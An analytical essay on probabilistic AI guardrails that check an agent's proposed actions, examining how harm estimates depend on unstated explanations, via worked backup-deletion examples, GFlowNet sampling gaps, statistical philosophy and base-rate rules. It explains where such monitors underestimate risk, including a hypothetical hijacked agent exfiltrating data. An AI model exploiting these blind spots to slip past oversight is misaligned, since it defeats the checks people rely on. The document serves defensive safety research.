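# Base-rate harm estimates for unrepresented explanations and the reference class problem

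## The part of a harm estimate that no stated explanation covers

In AI safety, a guardrail is a system that checks another AI system's proposed actions and can block them. A probabilistic guardrail estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks it if the estimate is above a threshold. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) describes one as part of a plan for a "Scientist AI", which would be trained to explain observations and not to pursue goals.

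Whether an action does harm usually depends on facts that the guardrail does not have. Suppose an AI agent working in a company's computer systems proposes to delete a folder of old backups. The company loses nothing if every file in the folder also exists somewhere else, but the loss may be permanent if one does not. In the 2025 plan, the guardrail takes a harm probability from each explanation and averages them, giving more weight to the more plausible explanations. Each weight is the explanation's Bayesian posterior, which is its prior (its probability before the data came in) multiplied by its likelihood (the probability it gives to the data), rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1. The prior falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the explanation down, so shorter explanations have higher priors.

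Averaging over explanations guards against overconfidence. Two explanations may fit the data equally well while only one predicts harm, and a system that happened to use only the other would allow the action.

But the average runs only over the explanations that the guardrail has. A represented hypothesis is one that the guardrail has stated or sampled and can query for a harm probability. There is always a further possibility, that none of the represented hypotheses is true, and this is the catch-all hypothesis. Its probability for a particular action is the residual weight, r. Write h for the probability of harm if the catch-all hypothesis is true, and the rules of probability give the total:

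P(harm) = (1 − r) × (average harm under represented hypotheses) + r × h

The guardrail can compute the average in the first term. For h, the catch-all harm rate, it has no hypothesis to query.

### A worked case

In a numerical version of the backups example, the guardrail represents two hypotheses. The first, that the folder holds only duplicates, has 90% of the weight that the two share and a harm probability of 0.1%. The second, that a few of the files are unique, has the other 10% and a harm probability of 1.1%. Their weighted average harm probability is 0.2%. The example also assumes a residual weight of 4% and a threshold of 1%.

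The represented hypotheses then contribute 0.96 × 0.2% = 0.192%, which leaves 0.808 percentage points before the total reaches the threshold. The catch-all hypothesis contributes 4% of h, so the total reaches the threshold when h is about 0.808% / 0.04 = 20.2%. The guardrail blocks the deletion if h is above that value and allows it if h is below. The total is 0.392% when h is 5% and 2.192% when h is 50%, although the guardrail has the same information about duplicates and unique files in both cases.

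Leaving out the second term still implies a value for h. If a guardrail ignores the remainder and rescales the probabilities of its represented hypotheses to sum to 100%, it gets 0.2%, the same result as setting h to 0.2%. If it instead keeps the factor of 0.96 and drops the second term, it sets h to zero. Both values are rather optimistic guesses about unstated explanations.

Every action has some residual weight, r, because no finite list of explanations is certain to include the true one. An action or request is an unexplained case only if all the represented hypotheses fit it badly, which makes r high. The backup deletion is an ordinary case, with r at 4%. Suppose that the agent, halfway through its tidying, asks to send a few kilobytes of random-looking data to a machine outside the company. Neither explanation of the folder makes that request at all likely, so r might be 60%. The table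 shows how the break-even value of h changes with r if the represented average stays at 0.2% and the threshold at 1%.

| Residual weight (r) | Contribution of represented hypotheses | Value of h at which the total reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.199% | none (the total is at most 0.699%) |
| 1% | 0.198% | 80.2% |
| 4% | 0.192% | 20.2% |
| 20% | 0.160% | 4.2% |
| 60% | 0.080% | 1.5% |

When the residual weight is below about 0.8%, no value of h can trigger a block, so the guardrail could work without estimating h. At 60%, the estimate is very nearly 0.6 times h, and almost any h large enough to be a concern blocks the action. An error in h therefore does the most damage when the stated explanations account for little of what is happening and the residual weight is high.

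For the extreme end of this range Bengio and colleagues suggest refusing to estimate. Their guardrail would reject a query whose premise has a probability near zero, since conditional probabilities become unstable there and a capable AI system might exploit the instability. A refusal needs no h. It also does nothing for the 4% and 20% rows, where the guardrail has a workable explanation and some doubt about it. (Where r itself comes from is a further difficulty, because philosophers dispute whether a hypothesis that nobody has stated can have a likelihood. The 4% is simply an assumption of the example.)

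### Why plausible hypotheses go missing

No guardrail can list every possible explanation, so it has to sample. For this, the 2025 plan would build on generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which are neural networks that build an object step by step and are trained to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to a score. For theories the score is prior times likelihood, so a perfectly trained network would sample theories from the posterior. But training corrects the network only along the construction paths it samples, so it can keep missing a whole cluster of good theories if none of those paths come near the cluster.

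In *Mixture of GFlowNets*, Younis, Viviano and colleagues (2026) explain that proportional sampling is guaranteed only if a balance condition holds on every path, but training enforces the condition only on visited paths. The training error can therefore look converged while the condition fails badly in regions the network has never found. In *Boosted GFlowNets*, Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2025) describe the feedback loop behind this. Once the network has found the high-scoring regions that are easy to reach, most of its samples land there, and the training signal from the hard-to-reach regions shrinks in proportion to how rarely they are sampled. This happens even if the network in theory gives every object some positive probability. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) describes another kind of neural sampler that also collapses while its training objective looks normal.

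Heavy sampling can leave most of the good answers unfound. In one genomic design task, Younis and colleagues knew in advance that there were 1,024 best solutions. Sixty-four networks that divided the space among themselves and exchanged samples found 39% of them, 64 independent networks found 31%, and 64 that pooled their training updates found 20%. These figures don't give a residual weight, because the number of solutions missed doesn't determine how much probability they hold, and designing genomes is different from explaining an agent's behaviour. A guardrail sampling theories about the world also couldn't count what it missed in this way, because it has no complete list of good theories to check its samples against.

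A hypothesis that the sampler never reached may still lie inside the model space, where the guardrail's language can state it and the guardrail could score and query it if it came up. For example, the hypothesis might be that the company's nightly copying job has been failing since March and the old folder holds the last good copies. More computation makes the sampler more likely to find it. Bengio and colleagues use the term "computational uncertainty" for uncertainty that more computation would reduce, rather than more data from the world. They also suggest giving the system all existing human scientific theories as candidates, which keeps it from overlooking a theory that somebody has already proposed but does not guarantee a better one.

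Other hypotheses lie outside the model space. Suppose the guardrail's theories can only describe files, programs and users, and a court has ordered the company to preserve the folder. Deleting the folder is then harmful for a reason that no theory in the space can express, so the sampler would never find that reason, however long it ran. The 2025 plan tries to make the space wide enough by not limiting the length of theories, but it doesn't specify which language to write them in.

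The residual weight pools both sorts of missing hypothesis, and a single h has to cover both. There is no obvious reason why a failed copying job, a court order and the thousands of other possibilities in the pool should make harm equally probable.

### Harm bounds that need the truth on the list

We could do without h if we could prove that the represented hypotheses are enough. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, prove something like this under a condition. They begin with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its harm predictions, the correct member may be in the minority and be outweighed. If it uses its most pessimistic member's prediction, the result is sure to be at least as high as the correct one. Their bounds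 refine this pessimistic rule by accounting for some members being more plausible than others.

The simpler bound applies when the data are independent draws from one fixed source. It uses the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. After enough data, the harm probability under that theory is at least as high as under the true one. This is because the true theory eventually has the highest posterior weight, so a different theory can have a larger product only by giving harm a higher probability. The theorem guarantees that a finite amount of data is enough but does not give the amount.

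In practice an agent's actions affect what it observes next, so the draws are not independent. For that setting, the 2024 paper ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest harm probability among the kept theories. If α is smaller than an acceptable failure probability δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is kept at every step, so the highest harm probability among the kept theories is never below the true harm probability.

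Both results require the true theory to have a positive prior probability. In the second bound, if that prior is zero, α would have to be less than zero, and no such set exists. Bengio and colleagues state this requirement openly. They hope, in their list of open problems, that it might be removed by using partial explanations, which are closer to the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong.

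Their experiment meets the condition by construction. It uses a bandit, a standard test bed that simulates a slot machine, with ten arms. Each arm has ten visible features, each on or off, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count towards the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of those features it has switched on, and every pull adds random noise. If a reward exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes, which counts as harm and ends the episode. Otherwise the episode lasts up to 25 pulls. The agent favours the arms that it expects to give the highest rewards, and arms with higher rewards are also more likely to cause an explosion.

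The agent starts with equal weight on each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists. Across 10,000 episodes, a guardrail that averaged harm over the posterior had no explosions at strict thresholds and frequent ones at loose thresholds, and it generally earned less than a comparison guardrail that had the true theory. The results for the guardrail built on the second bound depended heavily on α. It rejected almost every action when α was near 0, so the agent rarely died but earned little, and it rejected few actions when α was near 1, so the agent often died. For the guarantee to hold with δ at 5%, α would have to be below 0.05 ÷ 1,024, or about one in 20,000, which is well within the range where the guardrail rejects almost every action.

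Even when the true theory is on the list, the guarantee requires a large sacrifice. The experiment does not test h, because the 1,024 theories include every one that could be true, so the residual weight is zero on every pull.

### What the posterior does when the truth is missing

The 2024 paper includes a remark about lists that omit the true theory. With independent data, the posterior then settles on the theories with the smallest relative entropy to the true one. Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much worse a theory predicts the data than the truth does. It is the average, over observations generated by the truth, of the logarithm of the truth's probability for an observation divided by the theory's. It is zero if the two agree everywhere. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a general theorem of this kind, and *The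 Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the version for a discrete list, which requires every theory on the list to have positive prior probability and one theory to be uniquely closest.

If two theories fit the data equally well on average, the posterior may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin where the only theories with any prior weight are equally biased in opposite directions, say a 60% chance of heads and a 40% chance. The log-odds between the two theories follow a random walk, so the posterior puts nearly all its weight on the 60% theory, later on the 40% theory, and keeps swinging between them forever. If the two theories gave different probabilities of harm, a guardrail's estimate would swing too.

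Suppose there is a single closest theory. It can fit the data nearly as well as the truth does without predicting harm nearly as well. Relative entropy, as *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) defines it, is an average over the contexts in which the data arise, so a context that rarely occurs gets little weight.

Suppose that in one situation in 10,000, an action does harm half the time. Theory A puts the harm there at 0.1% and is right about everything else. Theory B is right about the rare situation, but in every situation it gives some unrelated everyday event a probability of 52.5% when the true figure is 50%. The relative entropy (in natural logarithms) is about 0.0003 for theory A and 0.0013 for theory B. With enough data, correct updating favors theory A because it predicts better on average, even though it understates the harm in the rare situation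 500-fold.

Statisticians have long warned about estimates from models that leave out the true explanation. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013) gives the example of using Bayesian updating to fit a bell curve to data from some other distribution. The closest bell curve can be wrong by orders of magnitude about quantities such as extreme quantiles, and rare harms tend to fall in those extremes. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) describes the effect of a wrong model on the quantities of interest as ranging from "non-existent to profound", and recommends checking the model by means other than Bayesian updating.

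Theories can even fit the data equally well and still imply different things about harm. The 2024 paper compares a theory on which the harm signal indicates that harm has occurred with one on which it indicates that somebody has recorded harm. As long as the recording works, the two theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative probabilities from those set by the priors. If the recording fails, the data favour the wrong theory.

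When the true theory is missing and a unique closest theory takes its place, the argument behind the bound for independent data shows only that the cautious estimate is at least as high as the closest theory's harm probability. The true harm probability can be higher than both. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the later Scientist AI paper, leaves a similar gap. It proves safety relative to the posterior and treats whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards as a separate question.

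A guardrail that allows for a remainder therefore still needs a value for h, and neither the 2024 bounds nor the 2025 plan provides one. One candidate is an average harm rate, the share of past actions, incidents or similar cases that turned out harmful. Bengio and colleagues do not propose this, so it would be an addition to their method. It would at least let the guardrail decide on the backup deletion. With an average of 3%, the total is 0.312% and the agent deletes the folder. With an average of 30%, taken from a different collection of past cases, the total is 1.392% and the guardrail blocks the deletion.

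## Can an unstated hypothesis assign a probability to harm?

An average harm rate can estimate h only if h has a value. Philosophers of science have long argued about a similar quantity, the likelihood of the catch-all hypothesis, which is the probability of an observation if none of the stated hypotheses is true. In a medical example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor lists the known diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms, and the catch-all is that an unknown disease is the cause. When somebody discovers a new disease, it moves from the catch-all to the list. But it is hard to say how probable a fever is given a disease that nobody has described yet.

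Write C for the catch-all hypothesis and E for the observation. C is true when one of the unstated hypotheses U₁, U₂ and so on is true, so its likelihood is their weighted average:

P(E | C) = P(U₁ | C) × P(E | U₁) + P(U₂ | C) × P(E | U₂) + …

The catch-all harm rate has the same form, with harm in place of the observation and with weights that already take the observation into account:

h = P(U₁ | C, E) × P(harm | U₁, E) + P(U₂ | C, E) × P(harm | U₂, E) + …

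Nobody has a list of the U's or their weights. If that means the catch-all has no likelihood, it also means h has no value.

### Savage's "something else"

In a discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that the probabilities of hypotheses add up to 1 and likelihoods don't. George Barnard, also a statistician, replied that the probabilities add up to 1 only if the list contains every hypothesis that could explain the data, and that nobody can ever write such a list.

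Savage finished the list of hypotheses with "something else". He thought that, in principle, a person has probabilities for observations given "something else", just as they do given any other hypothesis. He conceded that in practice these probabilities would be especially vague, and called this "an unpleasant reality". He said the method works if we can honestly regard "something else" as rather improbable.

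Barnard objected that a hypothesis is useful here only if it lets us calculate probabilities for the data, and "something else" is too poorly defined to give the probability that a penny lands heads. The same objection applies to harm. A guardrail can use the hypothesis "the folder holds only duplicates" to infer something about what happens if an agent deletes the folder, but it can't infer anything from "something else is going on".

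If Savage is right, h exists but is vague, and a vague value is sometimes enough to make a decision. In the backups example, where r is 4%, the guardrail allows the deletion for any h below 20.2%, so knowing only that h is between 1% and 15% is enough. But when r is 60%, the break-even value is 1.5%, which falls inside that range, so the range no longer settles the decision. Savage's condition also fails in this case, because "something else" is no longer improbable.

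Dennis Lindley, another statistician in the discussion, thought Barnard's point was irrelevant. He argued that a posterior describes only how probability divides among the hypotheses people have suggested, assuming there are no new ones. The remaining hypotheses can have some prior probability ε, and if someone proposes a brilliant new one, it can be added then. Barnard replied that ε could be anything up to 1, and that the choice of letter "has an emotional significance", since ε usually denotes a small number.

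Barnard's more serious point was about comparisons. Suppose we examine two pennies and conclude that each has a one-third probability of being fair, but we considered different alternatives for each. He saw no reason why the two results should lead to the same action, since each depends on its own list of alternatives. A guardrail makes this kind of comparison when it holds thousands of actions to one threshold, because the list of represented hypotheses is different for each action. It treats a 0.2% harm probability the same whether the list behind it was thorough or poor.

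Lindley replied that a third is a third, and that he would bet at 2 to 1 in either case. Barnard said this held only if you knew that the condition was true. The statistician I. J. Good then suggested a conditional bet, which is void if the condition is false. That works for gambling, but a guardrail can't use it, because the folder stays deleted even if the true explanation was missing from the list.

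### Comparing only the stated theories

The philosopher Abner Shimony named the catch-all in a 1970 essay on scientific inference. He later restated the essay's central principle in *Vindication*, writing that a seriously proposed hypothesis should get a prior high enough to give it a chance of eventual acceptance. This open-mindedness extends to hypotheses that nobody has proposed. Salmon writes in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* that Shimony wanted fairly low priors for the stated hypotheses and a fairly high one for the catch-all, because experience has taught us that science is difficult and frustrating. That is a reason for a guardrail to keep r well above zero, but it has no bearing on h, since the difficulty of finding the right explanation isn't evidence of whether that explanation is dangerous.

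Wesley Salmon, also a philosopher of science, accepted the catch-all but saw no way to determine its likelihood. In *The Appraisal of Theories*, Salmon (1990) calls the question "utterly intractable" because answering it would require predicting the future history of science. Some theories in the catch-all would make the present evidence certain, so their likelihood is 1. But the likelihood of the catch-all as a whole also depends on all its other members and their weights.

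His way out is to stop evaluating theories one at a time. For two stated theories T₁ and T₂, Bayes's theorem gives

P(T₁ | E) / P(T₂ | E) = [P(T₁) × P(E | T₁)] / [P(T₂) × P(E | T₂)]

When a scientist compares two theories, the catch-all's likelihood appears only in P(E), the overall probability of the evidence. P(E) is the denominator of both posteriors, so it cancels in their ratio. The scientist therefore doesn't need the catch-all's likelihood to decide which theory to prefer.

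A guardrail needs more than the ratio between stated theories, because it has to compare the total probability of harm with a threshold of 1%, and the ratio doesn't determine that total. In the backups example, the two represented hypotheses have posterior probabilities of 86.4% and 9.6% if r is 4%, and 36% and 4% if r is 60%. The ratio is 9 to 1 in both cases, but in the second the total probability of harm could be anywhere from 0.08% to 60.08%, depending on h.

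Salmon's method doesn't work when applied directly to "harm" and "no harm" as if they were the two competing theories, because each is partly made up of unstated explanations. Some members of the catch-all lead to harm and others don't, so the ratio contains h and 1 − h, and neither cancels.

Salmon says that his formulas give only comparative evaluations, and one of his own examples shows how much a comparison can leave out. In 1831, when the wave theory of light was winning against the particle theory, the Scottish optician David Brewster reported on the state of optics. He had discovered that some gases absorb light of one very precise colour while letting through light that is only slightly different. He couldn't see how the wave theory would explain this, and he had no particle-theory explanation either. We now know that this absorption was connected with the structure of atoms and that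 both theories were in trouble. With hindsight, Salmon writes, the catch-all was looking very strong. The ratio between the two theories could not have shown this, because evidence that is equally awkward for both leaves the ratio unchanged.

Rowbottom, in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, raises a similar objection to Salmon, asking what justifies the step from relative to absolute confirmation. If somebody thinks of a serious new rival that predicts the evidence just as well, the absolute support for the old theory can drop considerably. An engineer could still use Salmon's ratio to decide which explanation of a deletion to check first, but the ratio can't determine whether the guardrail should allow the deletion.

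### Leaving the probability open

In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) keep the catch-all in the calculation without giving it a definite number, an approach they call open-minded Bayesianism. In their example, a food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes a dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests come back positive.

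The probability of that result is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, for a careless one. If the two hypotheses started out equally probable, the careless kitchen is more than three million times as probable as the careful one. An inspector who considered only these two hypotheses would be practically certain that the kitchen was careless. But the result was very improbable on both, which leads her to think that the test strips may have been contaminated, in which case five positives were certain. With equal priors, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

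In standard Bayesian updating, the hypothesis that the strips were contaminated would have had a probability of zero before the inspector thought of it, and no evidence can raise a probability from zero. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by treating the catch-all as the set of every probability function that no current theory produces. When the inspector thinks of contaminated strips, she takes that hypothesis out of the set, gives it a prior after the fact, and rescales the probabilities of the other hypotheses, keeping their ratios the same.

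Before that moment she has two ways to handle the catch-all. In the "vocal" version she writes down symbols for its prior and its likelihood but gives them no values, so they also appear in the posteriors of all the other hypotheses. In the "silent" version she leaves the catch-all out and makes every probability conditional on the truth being among the stated hypotheses. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend using the silent version until a new theory comes up, and the vocal version while adding it. They accept that this only tells her what to believe supposing her list contains the truth.

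The silent version gives a guardrail no value for h. The vocal version gives it a range, which is 0 to 100% without further information. If r is 4% in the backups example, the total probability of harm is then between 0.192% and 4.192%, a range that includes the threshold. A cautious guardrail could set h to 100%, the top of its range, but it would then block every action whose residual weight is above about 0.8%, if the represented hypotheses look as safe as they do here. If the guardrail also leaves r unspecified, as the vocal version does, the total can be almost anything.

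This is an honest description of ignorance, and I think anyone who takes the catch-all seriously and adds nothing from outside will reach the same position.

 To narrow the range, a guardrail needs some reason to believe that unstated explanations are mostly harmless, or mostly not.

### The flawed safety argument

Risk analysts have faced the same problem under another name. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, examine risks with very low probabilities and very high stakes. Suppose that a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. As Ord and colleagues point out, this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. The full probability has two terms:

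P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

This is the guardrail's formula with different labels. The chance that the argument is flawed corresponds to r, and the probability of disaster if it is flawed corresponds to h. The match isn't perfect, because an arithmetic error can also make an argument flawed, even if no explanation is missing.

For illustration, they set both new quantities to one in a thousand. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure of one in a billion, which now adds almost nothing to the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to a more extreme number. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but the chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning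 is far larger.

Ord and colleagues cite evidence about how often arguments are flawed. One statistical estimate is that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received the scrutiny that the top journals do. Hospital staff get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. A safety argument for an earlier collider, the RHIC at Brookhaven, took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw. Two researchers found a gap in that argument after the collider had been running for five years.

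They have no comparable evidence about the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, so for the LHC they work backwards from an acceptable level of risk. The feared disasters, such as a black hole that swallows the Earth, would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the second term, which is the probability of a flaw multiplied by the probability of disaster given a flaw, must be below 1,000 / 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in 10 million. Even on the generous assumption that the probability of a flaw is only 1 in 10,000, the probability of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%.

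The 0.15% is a ceiling, like the 20.2% in the backups example. Ord and colleagues do not estimate whether the real value is above or below it. They say that few would dispute how little idea we have of this number, and that it would be too bold to put it under the ceiling without a substantial argument. So the closest published precedent for putting a number on h only sets a value that h must not exceed. The people who want to go ahead have to show that h does not exceed it. A guardrail could adopt the same rule, but somebody would have to supply the argument for each kind of action, or the guardrail would block a great many harmless ones.

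Extra uncertainty could just as well lower the probability of disaster as raise it. Ord and colleagues agree that this is possible in general, but reply that when a report puts the probability at one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. Their argument is weaker when the average probability of harm across a guardrail's represented hypotheses is 0.2%, since many unstated explanations could imply a lower probability than that.

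Another objection is that the argument proves too much, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible mechanism for this, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel. They don't cancel in a guardrail that only compares the harm from acting with a threshold, because it never counts the harm from blocking. If it gave every action the same h, it would treat the pencil and the collider alike whenever their residual weights were equal.

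They also recommend adding independent safety arguments, so that a disaster requires all of them to fail. The LHC analysis used three such arguments about black holes. For a guardrail, the equivalent is to find more good explanations, which lowers r but leaves h unknown.

### When a surprise makes the catch-all probable

Keeping r tiny and ignoring it because h is hard to pin down can go badly wrong. Fitelson and Thomason (2008) use an urn example to show why in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*.

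Somebody flips a fair coin until it lands heads, then fills an urn with 10¹⁵ balls whose labels depend on the number of flips. If the first heads comes on flip one, theory A is true, and every ball is labelled "A" except one labelled "Z". If it comes on flip two, theory B is true, and every ball is labelled "B" except one labelled "Z". This continues through the alphabet to theory Z, on which every ball is labelled "Z". (If 26 flips produce no heads, the process starts again.) Theory A has a prior of about 0.5, theory B about 0.25, and theory Z about 1.5 in 100 million.

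You draw one ball and it is a "Z". On theory A the chance of this was 1 in 10¹⁵, so its prior times its likelihood is 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. For theory Z the product is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is about 30 million times as large. Theory Z is now almost certain, and the probability of theory A has collapsed to about 3 in 100 million. (Fitelson and Thomason print 3 in 10 million, but their own inputs give the lower figure.)

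Suppose you had left out the three least probable theories, X, Y and Z, which together had a prior of about 1 in 10 million, to save effort. All the theories you kept give a "Z" ball the same tiny probability, so drawing one doesn't change their relative probabilities. Theory A stays at about 0.5, which is too high by a factor of about 15 million.

Fitelson and Thomason make the same point about a theory that nobody has mentioned. If every photograph from space showed the Earth as a tetrahedron, someone who had considered only other shapes could remain nearly certain that it is round, because none of their alternatives predicts the photographs either.

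They conclude that it is safe to ignore unknown theories only if at least one known theory gives the observation a reasonably high probability, or if it is certain that no unknown theory makes the observation very probable. Both conditions rest on the requirement that prior times likelihood, summed over the known theories, is not much smaller than the same sum over the omitted ones. The food inspector met neither condition, because her better hypothesis gave the five positives a probability of about 1 in 3,000, while contaminated strips made them certain.

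A guardrail is in the inspector's position when the agent that was tidying backups asks to send random-looking data to an outside machine. Suppose that r was 4% before the request, and that both represented hypotheses give such a request a probability of 1 in 1,000. If p is its probability under the catch-all, the new residual weight is

r = 0.04p / (0.04p + 0.96 × 0.001)

If p is also 1 in 1,000, r stays at 4%. If p is 3.6%, r rises to 60%, and if p is 50%, r rises to about 95%. So calculating r requires p, the likelihood that Salmon called intractable, which is also closely related to h. The guardrail can detect that its own hypotheses fit badly, but how far r should rise depends on how well the unstated ones fit.

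The surprise also changes h, because it shifts weight within the catch-all towards the explanations that made it more likely. Suppose we could see inside the catch-all. Innocent explanations have 95% of the weight, and under them an action does harm 0.5% of the time. The other 5% is on the possibility that an attacker has hijacked the agent, in which case the probability of harm is 90%. Before any request, h is about 5%.

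The table compares the data transfer with another surprising request from the agent, to create an empty file named after the day of the week. To keep the arithmetic simple, the harm probabilities under each explanation are the same for both requests, and each request again has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the represented hypotheses.

| Request | Probability if hijacked | Probability if innocent | New r | New h | Total harm |
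|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send data outside | 70% | 0.1% | 60% | 88% | 53% |
| Create an empty file | 0.1% | 3.8% | 60% | 0.6% | 0.45% |

Both requests start from the same h and raise the residual weight to 60%, but the guardrail should block the data transfer and allow the empty file. If it kept using the old h of 5%, it would calculate a total risk of about 3.1% for both. It would then block the harmless request and estimate the risk of the dangerous one at about a seventeenth of its real value.

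Barnard would rightly have objected to looking inside the catch-all. A guardrail that could identify the hijacking and assign it a weight would add it to the represented hypotheses. In practice, the guardrail can detect only that its explanations no longer fit, so it can't do the reweighting shown in the table. An average harm rate over all past actions can't replace that reweighting, because it would correspond to the 5% from before the surprise.

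## The average harm rate and what it assumes

An average harm rate gives the guardrail a value for h without requiring it to look inside the catch-all. Philosophers call the reasoning behind it direct inference. If 2% of a factory's light bulbs are faulty, and all you know about a bulb is that it came from that factory, you give it a 2% chance of being faulty. For a proposed action, the argument goes like this:

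1. The action belongs to a class C.
2. A share b of the past actions in C turned out harmful.
3. Nothing else known about the action bears on whether it is harmful.
4. So h = b.

The first premise is easy to satisfy, perhaps too easy, because the backup deletion belongs to many classes at once, such as deletions, actions by this agent, and actions taken on a Tuesday. The second can be checked by counting, provided that someone recorded how past actions turned out.

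The third assumption is harder to defend. In *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, Thorn describes it as assuming that the case is as likely to have the property as a member of the class picked at random. He says that specifying exactly when this is reasonable is an open problem.

It is especially awkward here because anyone who uses b for h supposes that all the guardrail's explanations of the action are wrong, and the third premise has to hold given that extra fact. The harm rate of deletions in general is a good guide to misunderstood deletions only if the misunderstanding makes no difference to the harm rate.

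### The case for using it

The average harm rate is a better choice for h than zero or 100% because it uses evidence from past actions. If the record contains both harmful and harmless actions, the average lies strictly between zero and 100%, so the catch-all contributes to the estimate without automatically dominating it. We can also check the average against later outcomes. If a guardrail uses 0.3% for the next 10,000 cases of some kind, we should see about 30 harms, and 200 would be strong evidence that the figure was wrong.

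Thorn also proves a result in its favour. If you have to give every member of a class the same probability because you can't tell them apart, no other number gets a better total score than the class's actual frequency, on any proper scoring rule. (A scoring rule measures the accuracy of probabilities, and it is proper if a forecaster can expect to do best by reporting what she really believes.) In a class of 10,000 actions, 30 of them harmful, giving every action a probability of 0.3% produces a total squared error of 29.9, compared with 52 for giving every action 5%.

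Thorn considers the objection that some cases matter more than others, so a different policy might do better in the important ones. He answers that any sign that identifies the important cases also divides the class into smaller classes, and his result then applies to each of those. The residual weight that a guardrail computes for every action is such a sign, because it distinguishes unexplained cases from ordinary ones. Thorn's result therefore favours the harm rate among the unexplained cases, if anyone knows it, over the harm rate of the whole class.

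### Turning a record into a rate

The simplest estimate of b is k/n, the number of harms divided by the number of actions. It works well for long records with a fair number of harms. For a record with no harms, the estimate is zero, which is hard to believe after 20 actions and still a slightly stronger claim than the record supports after 10,000.

Laplace's rule of succession avoids the zero by using (k + 1)/(n + 2). Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, call it the oldest Bayesian account of this kind of induction after Bayes's own. Zabell (1989) explains that the formula follows from assuming that the trials are independent and that every possible value of the underlying rate was equally likely beforehand. Under the second assumption, a 90% harm rate was initially as plausible as a 1% rate, which few people would accept for routine office work.

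Rougier (2015), in *Exchangeability, the 'Histogram Theorem', and population inference*, shows that the extra counts make Laplace's estimate a weighted average of k/n and an even split between the possible outcomes. The weight on the even split shrinks as the record grows. With two outcomes, harm and no harm, the rule pulls every estimate towards 50%. Rougier's rule of thumb is that Laplace's estimate differs appreciably from k/n only if the number of cases is less than about nine times the number of possible outcomes, which here means fewer than 18 actions. This holds for the gap in percentage points, but for rare harms the ratio between the estimates can still be large in much longer records.

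Doctors use a third formula for records with no harms. If the chance of harm is p, the chance of n harmless cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so after n harmless cases we can be 95% confident that the chance of harm is at most about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this "rule of three" when they read reports of perfect safety. They applied it to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations with no recorded major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limit ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.

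| Record | k/n | Laplace | Rule of three (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 harms in 10,000 actions | 0.30% | 0.31% | does not apply |
| 0 harms in 10,000 actions | 0% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 0 harms in 100 actions | 0% | 0.98% | 3% |
| 0 harms in 20 actions | 0% | 4.5% | 15% |

The rule of three gives an upper limit on h. If a guardrail uses that limit as its estimate of h, it will give an action from a class with 20 harmless precedents a catch-all harm rate 500 times that of an action from a class with 10,000, purely because the first class is smaller. Eypasch and colleagues warn that a higher limit from a small series doesn't mean the operation is more dangerous. The problem also arises in drug regulation. Regulators require the rule for side effects that never appeared in trials and were found only after a drug went on sale, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating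 safety signals* notes that the rule can overstate how frequent these effects are.

Combining several such limits gives a result more pessimistic than the 5% level suggests, according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. A guardrail that multiplied a cautious r by a cautious h would have this problem. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative", which means stating what you actually believe about the rate before seeing the data and carrying the whole range of uncertainty through to the decision.

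None of this matters much for a long record. Suppose the company's log covers 10,000 past actions, of which 30 did harm. Then k/n is 0.3%, and for the backup deletion

P(harm) = 0.96 × 0.2% + 0.04 × 0.3% = 0.192% + 0.012% = 0.204%

This is well below the threshold of 1%, so the guardrail allows the deletion.

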